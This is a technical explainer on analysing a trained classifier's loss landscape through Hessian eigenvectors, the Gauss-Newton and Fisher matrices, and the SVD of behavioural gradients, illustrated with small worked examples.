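# Analysing the loss landscape of a trained classifier with Hessian eigenvectors and the SVD of behavioural gradients

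## What are the Hessian and the behavioural gradients of a trained classifier?

A neural-network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs of handwritten digits, into a fixed set of classes. Its output depends on numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the loss, a measure of error, is small on a set of labelled examples. The loss landscape is the surface formed by treating each weight as a coordinate and the loss as the height. A trained classifier is one point on this surface, usually a low one.

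Two matrices of derivatives describe a classifier near its trained parameters. The Hessian holds the second derivatives of the loss, and the parameter Jacobian holds the first derivatives of the network's outputs. The rows of the Jacobian are also called behavioural gradients. Both matrices are enormous, so people study the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian and the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian. Approximations to the Hessian are already used to optimise networks, to prune them and to trace a model's outputs back to its training examples (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025, *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*). The Jacobian has a newer use in interpretability. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) uses it to look for the features that a network has learned.

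### The classifier and its loss

All the trainable weights of the network, usually called its parameters, form one vector $\theta$ of length $P$. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) calculates the full Hessian of a small network with $P$ of about 5,000. An ordinary image classifier has millions of parameters.

Given an input $x$, the network computes $C$ raw scores $f(x,\theta)$, one per class. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

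$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j}}$$

For instance, logits of 2, 1 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities.

The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y$ for an example whose correct class is $y$. In the case above it comes to 0.35 if the first class is correct and 3.35 if the third is. The other common choice is squared error, half the sum of squared differences between the outputs and a vector of target values. It belongs mainly to regression, where the network predicts quantities and not classes, but it makes the algebra simpler and many theoretical arguments start from it. For either one, the total loss on a dataset of $N$ examples is

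$$L(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_n,\theta),\,y_n\big)$$

A language model is also a classifier in this sense. At each position in a text, its classes are the entries of its vocabulary, so $C$ is very large.

### The loss near the trained weights

Call the trained weights $\theta^*$ and let $\delta$ be a small change to them. The second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss at the new point by a constant, a linear term and a quadratic term:

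$$L(\theta^*+\delta) \approx L(\theta^*) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the vector of the $P$ first derivatives of the loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, the $P \times P$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial^2 L/\partial\theta_i\partial\theta_j$. The Hessian is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. To first order, $H\delta$ is also the change in the gradient when the weights move by $\delta$, as described in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture.

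The gradient $g$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training repeatedly steps the other way. Progress stops where the gradient is zero, so at the end of training $g$ should be close to zero and the quadratic term should account for nearly all of the change in loss. In practice, $g$ usually does not reach exactly zero. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small random batches of data. Sagun and colleagues remark that gradients stay small without reaching machine precision, even long after the loss has stopped falling meaningfully.

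Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its logits lowers the cross-entropy loss further, so the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gives the total a minimum, but there the gradient of the penalty balances that of the loss, so the loss itself still has a small gradient $g$. This gradient matters most for very short steps. Along a unit direction $v$ with curvature $\lambda$, the quadratic term in the change in loss exceeds the linear term only for steps longer than about $2|g^\top v|/|\lambda|$, which can be large where the curvature is tiny.

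An eigenvector $v$ of $H$ is a vector that $H$ only rescales, so $Hv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If the gradient is zero, a step of length $t$ along a unit eigenvector changes the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda t^2$. The eigenvalue is therefore the curvature of the landscape in that direction. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 1 if $\lambda = 200$, and by 0.0001 if $\lambda = 0.02$. The largest eigenvalue is often called the sharpness.

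The Hessian is symmetric, so it has $P$ eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Any change to the weights splits into components $c_1,\dots,c_P$ along them, and the quadratic term becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$. These directions are used instead of the individual weights because they remove the cross terms. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. When two eigenvalues are equal, only the plane spanned by their eigenvectors is meaningful, because the pair a computer returns is an arbitrary choice within it.

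At a point where the gradient is zero, the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues describe the local shape of the loss. If all are positive, the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, with the loss curving up in some directions and down in others. If none are negative but at least one is zero, the point may or may not be a minimum. In *Taylor Approximations*, Grosse gives the example of $-w^4$, whose second derivative is zero at $w=0$ even though the function decreases on both sides. Trained networks do not fit neatly into any of these cases. Sagun and colleagues still found negative eigenvalues after training had stalled, though they were much smaller in magnitude than the largest positive ones.

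All of this assumes a smooth loss, which many networks do not quite have. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has a kink at zero. Grosse advises that one can usually ignore the kinks and compute the derivatives anyway. However, *Curvature in the Looking-Glass* (2024) reports that the Hessian does not always approximate the curvature of the loss well near such discontinuities in the gradient.

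### An example with two weights

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden unit, one output and two weights, $a$ and $b$. Without any nonlinearity it computes $f(x) = abx$. Give it two training examples, input 1 with target 1 and input 2 with target 2, and use squared error. The total loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2ab-2)^2 = \tfrac{5}{2}(ab-1)^2$$

Suppose training ends at $a=b=1$, where the loss and its gradient are both zero. The Hessian there has 5 in all four entries. Its eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 10, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 0. Raising both weights together changes the product $ab$ and worsens the fit, while raising one and lowering the other equally leaves the product nearly unchanged. A step of 0.1 raises the loss to about 0.054 in the first direction and to about 0.00006 in the second. The curvature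 along the second direction is zero only at $a=b=1$, so the loss still rises, in proportion to the fourth power of the step.

If the loss were the mean over the two examples, the eigenvalues would be 5 and 0, with the same eigenvectors. More generally, Dangel and colleagues write the loss as a factor $R$ times the sum over examples, where common choices for $R$ include $1$ and $1/N$. Scaling the loss by $R$ multiplies every eigenvalue by $R$ but doesn't change the eigenvectors or move the minima. Interpreting a published eigenvalue therefore requires knowing how the loss was defined. With $L$ defined as a sum, an eigenvalue of 500,000 on a dataset of 50,000 examples corresponds to an eigenvalue of 10 for the averaged loss. The squared-error loss in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, leaves out the factor of one half, so its eigenvalues are double those of the textbook formula.

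### Behavioural gradients

The vector $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. A behavioural gradient, $\nabla_\theta f_c(x_n,\theta)$, is the gradient of a single logit on a single input. It also has one entry per weight, which gives how sensitive the logit is to that weight.

The phrase "behavioural gradient" comes from *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a post by Vivek Hebbar (2022) on the AI Alignment Forum. Hebbar was trying to explain why some solutions lie in flatter parts of the landscape than others. The argument involves sets of weights that give identical outputs on the training data, and Hebbar needed a name to distinguish the gradient of an output from the gradient of the loss. The idea was not new; for example, *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (Baratin, George and colleagues, 2020) calls the same vectors tangent features.

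By the chain rule, the loss gradient on one example is a weighted sum of that example's behavioural gradients, where the weights are the network's errors on its outputs. For cross-entropy, the weight on class $c$ is $p_c - 1$ if $c$ is the correct class and $p_c$ otherwise. For squared error, it is the output minus the target. When a classifier is right and confident on an example, its loss gradient there is therefore close to zero, but its behavioural gradients can still be large. In the two-weight network, the loss gradient is zero on both examples, while the behavioural gradients are $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$.

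The total loss gradient can be zero even when the errors are not small, however, because contributions from different examples can cancel. Sagun and colleagues point out that a near-zero average gradient does not imply near-zero gradients for the individual samples. How far the behavioural gradients alone determine the Hessian depends partly on whether the total gradient is zero because the errors are small or because the contributions cancel.

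Stacking all the behavioural gradients gives the matrix $J$. It has one row for each pair of an example and a class, $NC$ rows in all, and one column for each weight. To first order, a weight change $\delta$ changes the stacked outputs by

$$\delta f \approx J\,\delta$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Hebbar, who worked with one output per example, made the gradients the columns of a matrix $G$, so $G$ is the transpose of $J$. In the optimisation literature, however, $G$ usually stands for the Gauss-Newton approximation to the Hessian.

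$J$ gets large quickly. Grosse notes that for a classifier with the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection, the rows for a single image contain billions of numbers. Lin calculates that with 1,000 examples, 100 classes and 100 million parameters, $J$ would take 40,000 gigabytes to store at 32-bit precision.

### The singular value decomposition

$J$ is not square, so it has no eigenvectors. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, does the corresponding job for a matrix of any shape, by writing it as a sum of simple pieces:

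$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{r} s_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each right singular vector $v_k$ is a unit vector with $P$ entries and gives a direction in parameter space. Each left singular vector $u_k$ is a unit vector with $NC$ entries, one for every pair of example and class. The right singular vectors are orthogonal to one another, and so are the left ones. The singular values $s_k$ are positive and, by convention, ordered from largest to smallest. The number of terms $r$ is the rank of $J$, which cannot exceed the smaller of $NC$ and $P$.

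Baratin and colleagues put this sum into the first-order formula for the outputs, which gives

$$\delta f \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} s_k\,(v_k^\top\delta)\,u_k$$

A weight change that moves a distance $c$ along $v_k$ adds $c\,s_k$ times the pattern $u_k$ to the outputs. Suppose that, in a digit classifier, $u_k$ had large positive entries for the class "4" and large negative entries for the class "9" on badly written digits, and was near zero everywhere else. A step along $v_k$ would then push the network towards classifying those digits as fours and leave its other outputs roughly unchanged. The singular value $s_k$ would be the size of that push per unit of distance in weight space.

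In the two-weight network the two rows of $J$ are parallel, so its SVD has only one piece. The right vector is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the left vector is $(1,2)/\sqrt{5}$, and the singular value is $\sqrt{10}$. The second entry of the left vector is twice the first because the output on the second example moves twice as far as the output on the first. The right vector is also the steep eigenvector of the Hessian, and its eigenvalue, 10, is the square of the singular value. The match is exact because the loss is squared error and the fit is perfect.

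Singular values can differ widely in a real network. Baratin and colleagues trained VGG11, a convolutional image classifier, for ten epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed its weights along the first 50 right singular vectors and along 50 random directions, and measured how much the outputs on test images changed. Most directions had almost no effect, and only those that lined up with the top singular vectors changed the outputs appreciably.

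The left singular vectors are also the eigenvectors of $JJ^\top$, the matrix of inner products between behavioural gradients, usually called the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). An eigenvector of the kernel for a single class assigns one number to each data point. Lin considers these eigenvectors candidates for learned features because a feature, as interpretability researchers use the term, also takes a value on every input.

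The Hessian describes how the loss responds to a change in the weights, and $J$ describes how the outputs respond. These responses can differ greatly for the same direction. For example, if a classifier's last layer adds a bias to each logit, raising all $C$ biases by the same amount raises every logit on every input. On 10,000 examples, a unit step in this direction moves the stacked outputs by a distance of 100, so the largest singular value of $J$ must be at least 100. But adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the cross-entropy stays the same and the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero in that direction.

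## How do the behavioural gradients determine the Hessian?

The loss depends on the weights through the logits, so its Hessian has two sources. One is the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits, and the other is the curvature of the logits as a function of the weights. The behavioural gradients are the first derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. They determine how much the first source contributes to the Hessian, but their values at a single point don't determine the second. The behavioural gradients therefore approximately determine the Hessian only where the curvature of the logits contributes little.

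### The chain rule

Write $\ell_n$ for the loss on example $n$ and $f_{nc}$ for the logit of class $c$ on that example. Differentiating the total loss once gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i} = \sum_{n,c} \frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial f_{nc}}\,\frac{\partial f_{nc}}{\partial\theta_i}$$

Each term is an error multiplied by an entry of a behavioural gradient. Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule produces two sums at the next differentiation:

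$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\partial\theta_j} = \sum_{n}\sum_{c,k} \frac{\partial f_{nc}}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial^2\ell_n}{\partial f_{nc}\,\partial f_{nk}}\,\frac{\partial f_{nk}}{\partial\theta_j} \;+\; \sum_{n,c}\frac{\partial\ell_n}{\partial f_{nc}}\,\frac{\partial^2 f_{nc}}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}$$

In matrix form this is

$$H = J^\top S J + \sum_{n,c} r_{nc}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_{nc}$$

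The output curvature $S$ is the $NC\times NC$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Its entries are zero outside one $C\times C$ block per example, because the loss on one example does not depend on the logits of another. The number $r_{nc}$ is the error on the logit $f_{nc}$, and $\nabla^2_\theta f_{nc}$ is the $P\times P$ matrix of that logit's second derivatives.

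The product $J^\top SJ$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, $G$, and the remaining sum is the residual term. For any weight change $\delta$, the curvature $\delta^\top G\delta$ equals $(J\delta)^\top S(J\delta)$, which is never negative because squared error and cross-entropy are both convex in the network's outputs. Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian can therefore arise only through the residual term, including the small ones that Sagun and colleagues found after training had stalled.

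The Gauss-Newton matrix is also the exact Hessian of a simplified problem. As Dangel and colleagues explain, this problem replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the current weights and keeps the same loss function. The outputs are then linear in the weights, so their second derivatives are zero and the residual term disappears. At the current weights, the simplified network has the same outputs and the same $J$ as the real one.

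Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested this simplification on a language model with 150 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens of text. They saved the model at every tenth of training and trained a linearised version of each saved model for another tenth. They then put the resulting weights back into the real network and measured its loss. With a batch size of 64, the linearised network started at the halfway point predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for only 1% of the training budget. When started at the 90% point, it did so for the entire remaining tenth. Replacing the cross-entropy with a quadratic of curvature $G$ gave worse predictions from the halfway point. From the 90% point the predictions were nearly as good as before, and stayed within 10% for 8.4% of the budget. Late in training, the slopes of the logits were therefore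 nearly enough to predict the course of the loss. The experiment did not measure the residual term, which Meterez and colleagues left to future work.

### Squared error

For squared error with the factor of one half, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs is the identity matrix, so $G = J^\top J$. If the network also fits every target exactly, all the errors $r_{nc}$ are zero and the residual term vanishes. Substituting the singular value decomposition of $J$ then gives

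$$H = J^\top J = \sum_k s_k^2\, v_k v_k^\top$$

The eigenvectors of the Hessian are the right singular vectors of $J$, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Directions orthogonal to every behavioural gradient have eigenvalue zero.

The two-weight network $f(x)=abx$ makes it possible to follow the residual term by hand. At $a=b=1$, with inputs 1 and 2, the rows of $J$ are $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ whatever the targets are. The second derivatives of each output are zero, except for the mixed derivative with respect to $a$ and $b$, which equals $x$. If the targets are $y = kx$, the Hessian is

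$$H = \begin{pmatrix}5&5\\5&5\end{pmatrix} + 5(1-k)\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

With $k=1$ the fit is perfect, and the Hessian has the same eigenvalues as $J^\top J$, 10 and 0. With $k=1.1$ the outputs are slightly too small, and the eigenvalues become 9.5 and 0.5. With $k=0.9$ the outputs are slightly too large, and the eigenvalues become 10.5 and −0.5.

The behavioural gradients are identical in the three cases, but raising one weight and lowering the other affects the error differently in each. A step of length $t$ in that direction changes the product $ab$ from 1 to $1-t^2/2$, so the outputs shrink slightly. This increases the error if the outputs were already too small and reduces it if they were too large. This effect does not appear in $J$ because the outputs change in proportion to $t^2$.

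In the cases with $k=1.1$ and $k=0.9$ the gradient of the loss is not zero, so training would continue and remove the error. The residual term does not vanish with the gradient in every network, but it can. The two-weight network, for example, cannot fit targets of 3 and 1. Its loss is lowest when $ab=1$, where the errors are −2 and 1. These errors cancel in both the gradient and the residual term, because in this network the first and second derivatives of an output are all proportional to $x$.

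A model with a single weight $\theta$ and outputs $\theta$ and $\theta^2$ lacks this property. If the targets are 3 and 0, the loss is lowest at $\theta=1$, where the errors are again −2 and 1. The slopes of the outputs there are 1 and 2, so the gradient is $(-2)(1) + (1)(2) = 0$. $J^\top J$ equals 5, but the Hessian equals 7. The difference is the second derivative of $\theta^2$, which is 2, multiplied by the second output's error, which is 1.

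The gradient can also be zero because the behavioural gradients are zero. At $a=b=0$ the two-weight network outputs zero on every input, and both rows of $J$ are zero. With targets $y=x$, the Hessian has eigenvalues 5 and −5, both from the residual term. The point is a saddle, but it would look completely flat in an analysis of $J$ alone.

### Softmax and the rank bound

Cross-entropy has a different output curvature. The errors are the probabilities, less 1 for the correct class, and that 1 is a constant. Differentiating the errors with respect to the logits of each example therefore gives

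$$S_n = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

For the logits 2, 1 and −1, with probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, this is

$$S_n = \begin{pmatrix}0.208&-0.183&-0.025\\-0.183&0.192&-0.009\\-0.025&-0.009&0.034\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $S_n$ does not depend on the correct label. Each of its rows sums to zero, because adding the same amount to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a weight change alters the logits of an example by $u_1,\dots,u_C$, then $u^\top S_n u$ is the variance of those changes over classes drawn with the predicted probabilities. A weight change therefore has large Gauss-Newton curvature if it changes the logits by very different amounts for classes to which the network assigns substantial probability.

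Since one direction in each $C\times C$ block has no curvature, each example contributes at most $C-1$ to the rank of $S$. It follows that

$$\mathrm{rank}(G) \le \min\big(P,\; N(C-1)\big)$$

*Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) gives the looser bound $NC$, which ignores the softmax constraint. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) reports that formulas for the rank of the Hessian matched the measured rank on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and MNIST when they used $C-1$ instead of $C$ to account for this constraint.

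On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound is 450,000. A classifier with 10 million weights would have at least 9.55 million directions in which $G$ has no curvature, however long it trained. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, so the bound exceeds a billion. An ordinary image classifier has fewer weights than that, so the bound places no limit on it. The bound also applies only to $G$, and the Hessian can have a higher rank. In the two-weight network with $k=1.1$, $G$ has rank 1 and the Hessian has rank 2.

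### When $J^\top J$ is the wrong matrix

Hebbar claims in a post on flat basins that, at a local minimum, the Hessian has the same rank as the matrix of behavioural gradients. The proof assumes squared error. In a comment on the post, Spencer Becker-Kahn wrote out the two parts of the Hessian and noted, as a correction, that removing the residual term leaves $J^\top SJ$, where $S$ is the Hessian of the loss in output space. This is a multiple of $J^\top J$ in general only if $S$ is a multiple of the identity. Becker-Kahn agreed that the rank claim holds for squared error when the outputs minimise the loss. Hebbar had already conceded that it could fail at a local minimum that is not global, but expected such cases to be extremely rare.

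The claims about rank and about eigenvectors fail for different reasons. $G$ and $J$ have the same rank if $S$ has no zero eigenvalues, because every weight change that alters the outputs then has positive curvature. With softmax, however, $S$ has one zero eigenvalue per example, in the direction that shifts all the logits equally, so $G$ can have lower rank than $J$.

The leading direction can change even when the ranks agree. For example, suppose a logistic regression classifier has the single logit $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and is evaluated on the inputs $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The behavioural gradients are the inputs themselves, so the leading right singular vector of $J$ lies along $\theta_1$, with squared singular value 4, compared with 1 along $\theta_2$. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.99 to the correct label for the first input and 0.5 for the second. For two classes the output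 curvature is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 for the first input and 0.25 for the second. The eigenvalues of $G$ are therefore about 0.04 along $\theta_1$ and 0.25 along $\theta_2$. The order is reversed because the model is much less certain about the second input. The logit is linear in the parameters, so there is no residual term and the whole difference comes from $S$.

The remedy is to build $S$ into the matrix before decomposing it. Since $S$ has no negative eigenvalues, it has a symmetric square root $S^{1/2}$, and

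$$G = (S^{1/2}J)^\top(S^{1/2}J)$$

The right singular vectors of $S^{1/2}J$ are the eigenvectors of $G$, and the squared singular values are the corresponding eigenvalues. The algebra is the same as for squared error, with $S^{1/2}J$ in place of $J$.

The symmetric square root isn't the only choice. Dangel and colleagues give an explicit factor for softmax, $B = \mathrm{diag}(\sqrt p) - p\sqrt{p}^{\,\top}$, with the square roots taken entry by entry. Multiplying out shows that $BB^\top = \mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. On each example, the row of $B^\top J$ for class $c$ is

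$$\sqrt{p_c}\,\Big(\nabla_\theta f_c - \sum_k p_k\nabla_\theta f_k\Big)$$

This is the behavioural gradient of the class minus the average over all classes, scaled by the square root of the class's probability. Subtracting the average removes any change shared by all the logits, and the scaling reduces the influence of classes to which the network assigns almost no probability. $B^\top J$ has the same right singular vectors and singular values as $S^{1/2}J$, because both products give the same $G$. The left singular vectors depend on the factor, so anyone who interprets them as patterns over examples and classes has to say which one they used.

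### Why confidence flattens the loss

The two-weight network becomes a classifier if $abx$ is the logit for label 1 and the logit for label 0 is always zero. Suppose the data are the input +1 with label 1 and the input −1 with label 0. On each example, the wrong label has probability $\varepsilon = 1/(1+e^{ab})$ and the output curvature is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The summed cross-entropy is $2\log(1+e^{-ab})$. If $ab = 1$, multiplying both weights by $\sqrt5$ raises $ab$ to 5, which makes the classifier much more confident without changing any decision.

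| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (√5, √5) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| Top squared singular value of $J$ | 4 | 20 |
| Output curvature per example | 0.197 | 0.0066 |
| Top eigenvalue of $G$ | 0.786 | 0.133 |
| Hessian eigenvalue along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.249 | 0.120 |
| Hessian eigenvalue along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.538 | 0.013 |

The logits became more sensitive to the weights, since the derivative of $ab$ with respect to one weight is the other weight. But the output curvature fell by a factor of 30 over the same change, which outweighed the fivefold rise in the squared singular value.

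Moving a distance of 0.1 along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ raises $ab$ by about 0.15 at the smaller weights and by about 0.32 at the larger ones. The probability of the correct label rises from 0.731 to 0.759 at the smaller weights and from 0.9933 to 0.9951 at the larger ones. The logit rises about twice as much at the larger weights, but the probability rises about 15 times less because softmax probabilities saturate near 0 and 1. Once the model is almost certain of the correct label, further increases in its logit hardly affect the loss.

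At weights $(1,1)$, the larger eigenvalue of the Hessian belongs to $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the direction that $J$ maps to zero, so the leading eigenvector of the Hessian is orthogonal to the leading right singular vector of $J$. This reversal occurs with only two examples, both already classified correctly, because the classifier is not yet confident. The residual term subtracts $2\varepsilon$, or 0.538, from the curvature along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and adds the same amount along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. At the larger weights this amount is only 0.013, and the usual order returns.

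Under cross-entropy, confidence alone does not make the residual term negligible compared with $G$, because the errors and the output curvature shrink together. Something similar to that does happen under squared error, where the errors shrink while the output curvature stays at 1. In this classifier the ratio of the residual term to the top eigenvalue of $G$ is $1/(2ab(1-\varepsilon))$, which falls from 0.68 to 0.10. Most of the fall comes from the growth of $ab$, because larger weights give larger behavioural gradients while the second derivatives of the logit stay the same size. With ordinary labels the errors never reach zero at finite weights, so the residual term cannot vanish through a perfect fit.

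The loss function therefore matters more than some discussions allow. In the classifier above, its derivatives with respect to the outputs determine whether the landscape grows steeper or flatter as the weights increase. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, a blog post about flat minima and generalisation, dismisses these derivatives as "obviously boring" because they only quantify how far the outputs are from the targets. That is fair for squared error but not for this classifier.

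*Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) contains a bound that covers any classifier with softmax. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the probability that the network assigns to wrong classes on example $n$. The largest eigenvalue of $S_n$ is at most its trace, which is $1-\|p\|^2$ and cannot exceed $2\varepsilon_n$. The absolute errors on the logits sum to exactly $2\varepsilon_n$. The Hessian of the loss on that example therefore satisfies

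$$\|H_n\| \le 2\varepsilon_n\Big(\|J_n\|^2 + \max_c\|\nabla^2_\theta f_{nc}\|\Big)$$

where $J_n$ contains the rows of $J$ for the example and the norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. If the quantities in brackets stay bounded, the whole Hessian shrinks to zero as the network grows certain of the correct answers. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) states the same result as a theorem about the top eigenvalue.

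The assumption of bounded derivatives looks doubtful, because training under cross-entropy tends to enlarge the weights and with them the behavioural gradients. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) argues that the assumption is stronger than necessary. In feed-forward networks, the derivatives grow roughly like a polynomial in the weights, while the misclassification probability falls exponentially, and the exponential decay outweighs the growth. This also happens in the example, where at $ab=10$ the top squared singular value of $J$ has reached 40 but the top eigenvalue of $G$ has fallen to 0.0018. The paper also notes that finite numerical precision prevents the loss and the Hessian from reaching zero in practice.

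*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) documents the effect late in training. Gradient descent kept increasing the margins of correctly classified examples, where the margin is the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the largest other logit. As the margins grew, the second derivatives of the loss on many examples fell, and so did the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix and the sharpness.

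The flattening requires predictions that are both confident and correct. Suppose a two-class classifier assigns a probability of only 0.01 to the recorded label of a mislabelled photograph. The output curvature is 0.0099, as low as for a confidently correct prediction, but the error is 0.99. The photograph therefore contributes almost nothing to $G$ but can contribute a lot to the residual term. Outputs that stay uncertain also prevent the flattening. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* discusses networks that reconstruct images pixel by pixel, where some curvature can remain because some pixel probabilities never approach their targets.

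### The behavioural loss

Another way to remove the residual term is to use a different loss. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to count the ways a network's weights can vary without changing what the network computes. The training loss is poorly suited to this because networks in use are often not at a minimum, and different functions can have the same average loss. In the two-weight network with targets $y=x$, for instance, $ab=0.9$ and $ab=1.1$ give the same loss but different outputs.

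They therefore defined the behavioural loss, which measures the distance from the outputs of the trained network itself:

$$L_B(\theta) = \frac1N\sum_{n}\big\|f(x_n,\theta)-f(x_n,\theta^*)\big\|^2$$

Its minimum value is zero, and the trained weights $\theta^*$ always attain it, even if training stopped early. Zero behavioural loss elsewhere means identical outputs on every example in the dataset. Applying the chain rule as before, each error is now $f(x_n,\theta)-f(x_n,\theta^*)$ up to a constant, and it is zero at $\theta^*$ by construction. The residual term vanishes, which leaves

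$$\nabla^2 L_B(\theta^*) = \frac2N J^\top J$$

Bushnaq and colleagues' printed formula omits the factor of 2, but this error doesn't affect the eigenvectors or the number of zero eigenvalues. In the two-weight network at $a=b=1$, the behavioural loss is $\tfrac52(ab-1)^2$ for any targets. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and 0 in all three earlier cases, including the one where the training loss's Hessian had a negative eigenvalue. As before, the loss has zero curvature along $(1,-1)$ but is not constant in that direction.

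For a classifier, squared distance between logits counts changes that don't affect the probabilities, such as adding the same constant to every logit. Bushnaq and colleagues mention an alternative, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the behavioural loss is the KL divergence from the trained network's probabilities to those at new weights, summed over the examples. The errors at $\theta^*$ are still zero, because they are differences between the two sets of probabilities. The output curvature is the usual $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, so the Hessian of this loss at $\theta^*$ is exactly $G$.

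$J^\top J$ describes which weight changes preserve the logits, and $G$ describes which ones preserve the predicted probabilities. Neither describes the training loss exactly unless the residual term is zero.

### The Fisher information matrix

Statisticians arrive at $G$ by another route. The Fisher information matrix is the average, over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, of the outer product of the gradient of the log-probability with itself. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) defines it as the covariance of this gradient. For a classifier, summed over the examples, it is

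$$F = \sum_n\sum_c p_{nc}\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_{nc}\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_{nc}\big)^\top$$

The gradient of $\log p_c$ is $\nabla_\theta f_c - \sum_k p_k\nabla_\theta f_k$, so the rows of $B^\top J$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities multiplied by $\sqrt{p_c}$. The product $(B^\top J)^\top(B^\top J)$ equals both $G$ and $F$, so $G = F$. Dangel and colleagues also prove this equality for squared error, where the model's predictions are normal distributions centred on the outputs. For both losses, the output curvature does not depend on the label, so averaging over labels drawn from the model leaves it unchanged.

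The Fisher matrix gives the local curvature of the KL divergence, which explains why the behavioural loss led to the same matrix. For a small weight change $\delta$, the divergence between the old and new predictions is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$. The predictions therefore change fastest along the eigenvectors of $G$ with large eigenvalues, whether or not the predictions are right.

Instead of the Fisher matrix, software often computes the empirical Fisher, which replaces the labels drawn from the model with the true labels of the dataset. This takes less computation because it needs only the gradient of the loss on each example. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) show in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher does not in general capture second-order information, and argue that the conditions under which it approaches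 the Fisher matrix are unlikely to hold in practice.

For the two-weight classifier at weights $(1,1)$, the top eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher is 0.289, against 0.786 for $G$. At $(\sqrt5,\sqrt5)$ it is 0.0009, against 0.133. The empirical Fisher contains the square of the errors, while $G$ is proportional to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so it shrinks faster than $G$ as the classifier improves. With squared-error loss, the empirical Fisher is exactly zero at a perfect fit, even though $J^\top J$ in the earlier example has an eigenvalue of 10. An analysis of a well-trained classifier should not use the empirical Fisher in place of $G$.

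### The neural tangent kernel

The eigenvectors of $J^\top J$ are the right singular vectors of $J$, and those of the eNTK, $JJ^\top$, are the left ones. For a singular value $s$ with vectors $u$ and $v$, both eigenvalues are $s^2$. The two matrices therefore share their nonzero eigenvalues, and either eigenvector gives the other through

$$v = \frac{J^\top u}{s}, \qquad u = \frac{Jv}{s}$$

In the two-weight network with inputs 1 and 2, the kernel is

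$$JJ^\top = \begin{pmatrix}2&4\\4&8\end{pmatrix}$$

which also has eigenvalues 10 and 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes each entry as a measure of how similarly two training examples respond to a very small weight update.

The kernel also determines how quickly errors shrink under squared error. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta J^\top r$, where $r$ lists the errors, which changes the outputs by about $-\eta JJ^\top r$. Errors along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue shrink quickly, while errors along one with eigenvalue zero do not change. The errors −2 and 1, which the two-weight network could not remove when its targets were 3 and 1, form an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. If the kernel has no zero eigenvalues, some small movement of the weights can correct any pattern of errors on the training set.

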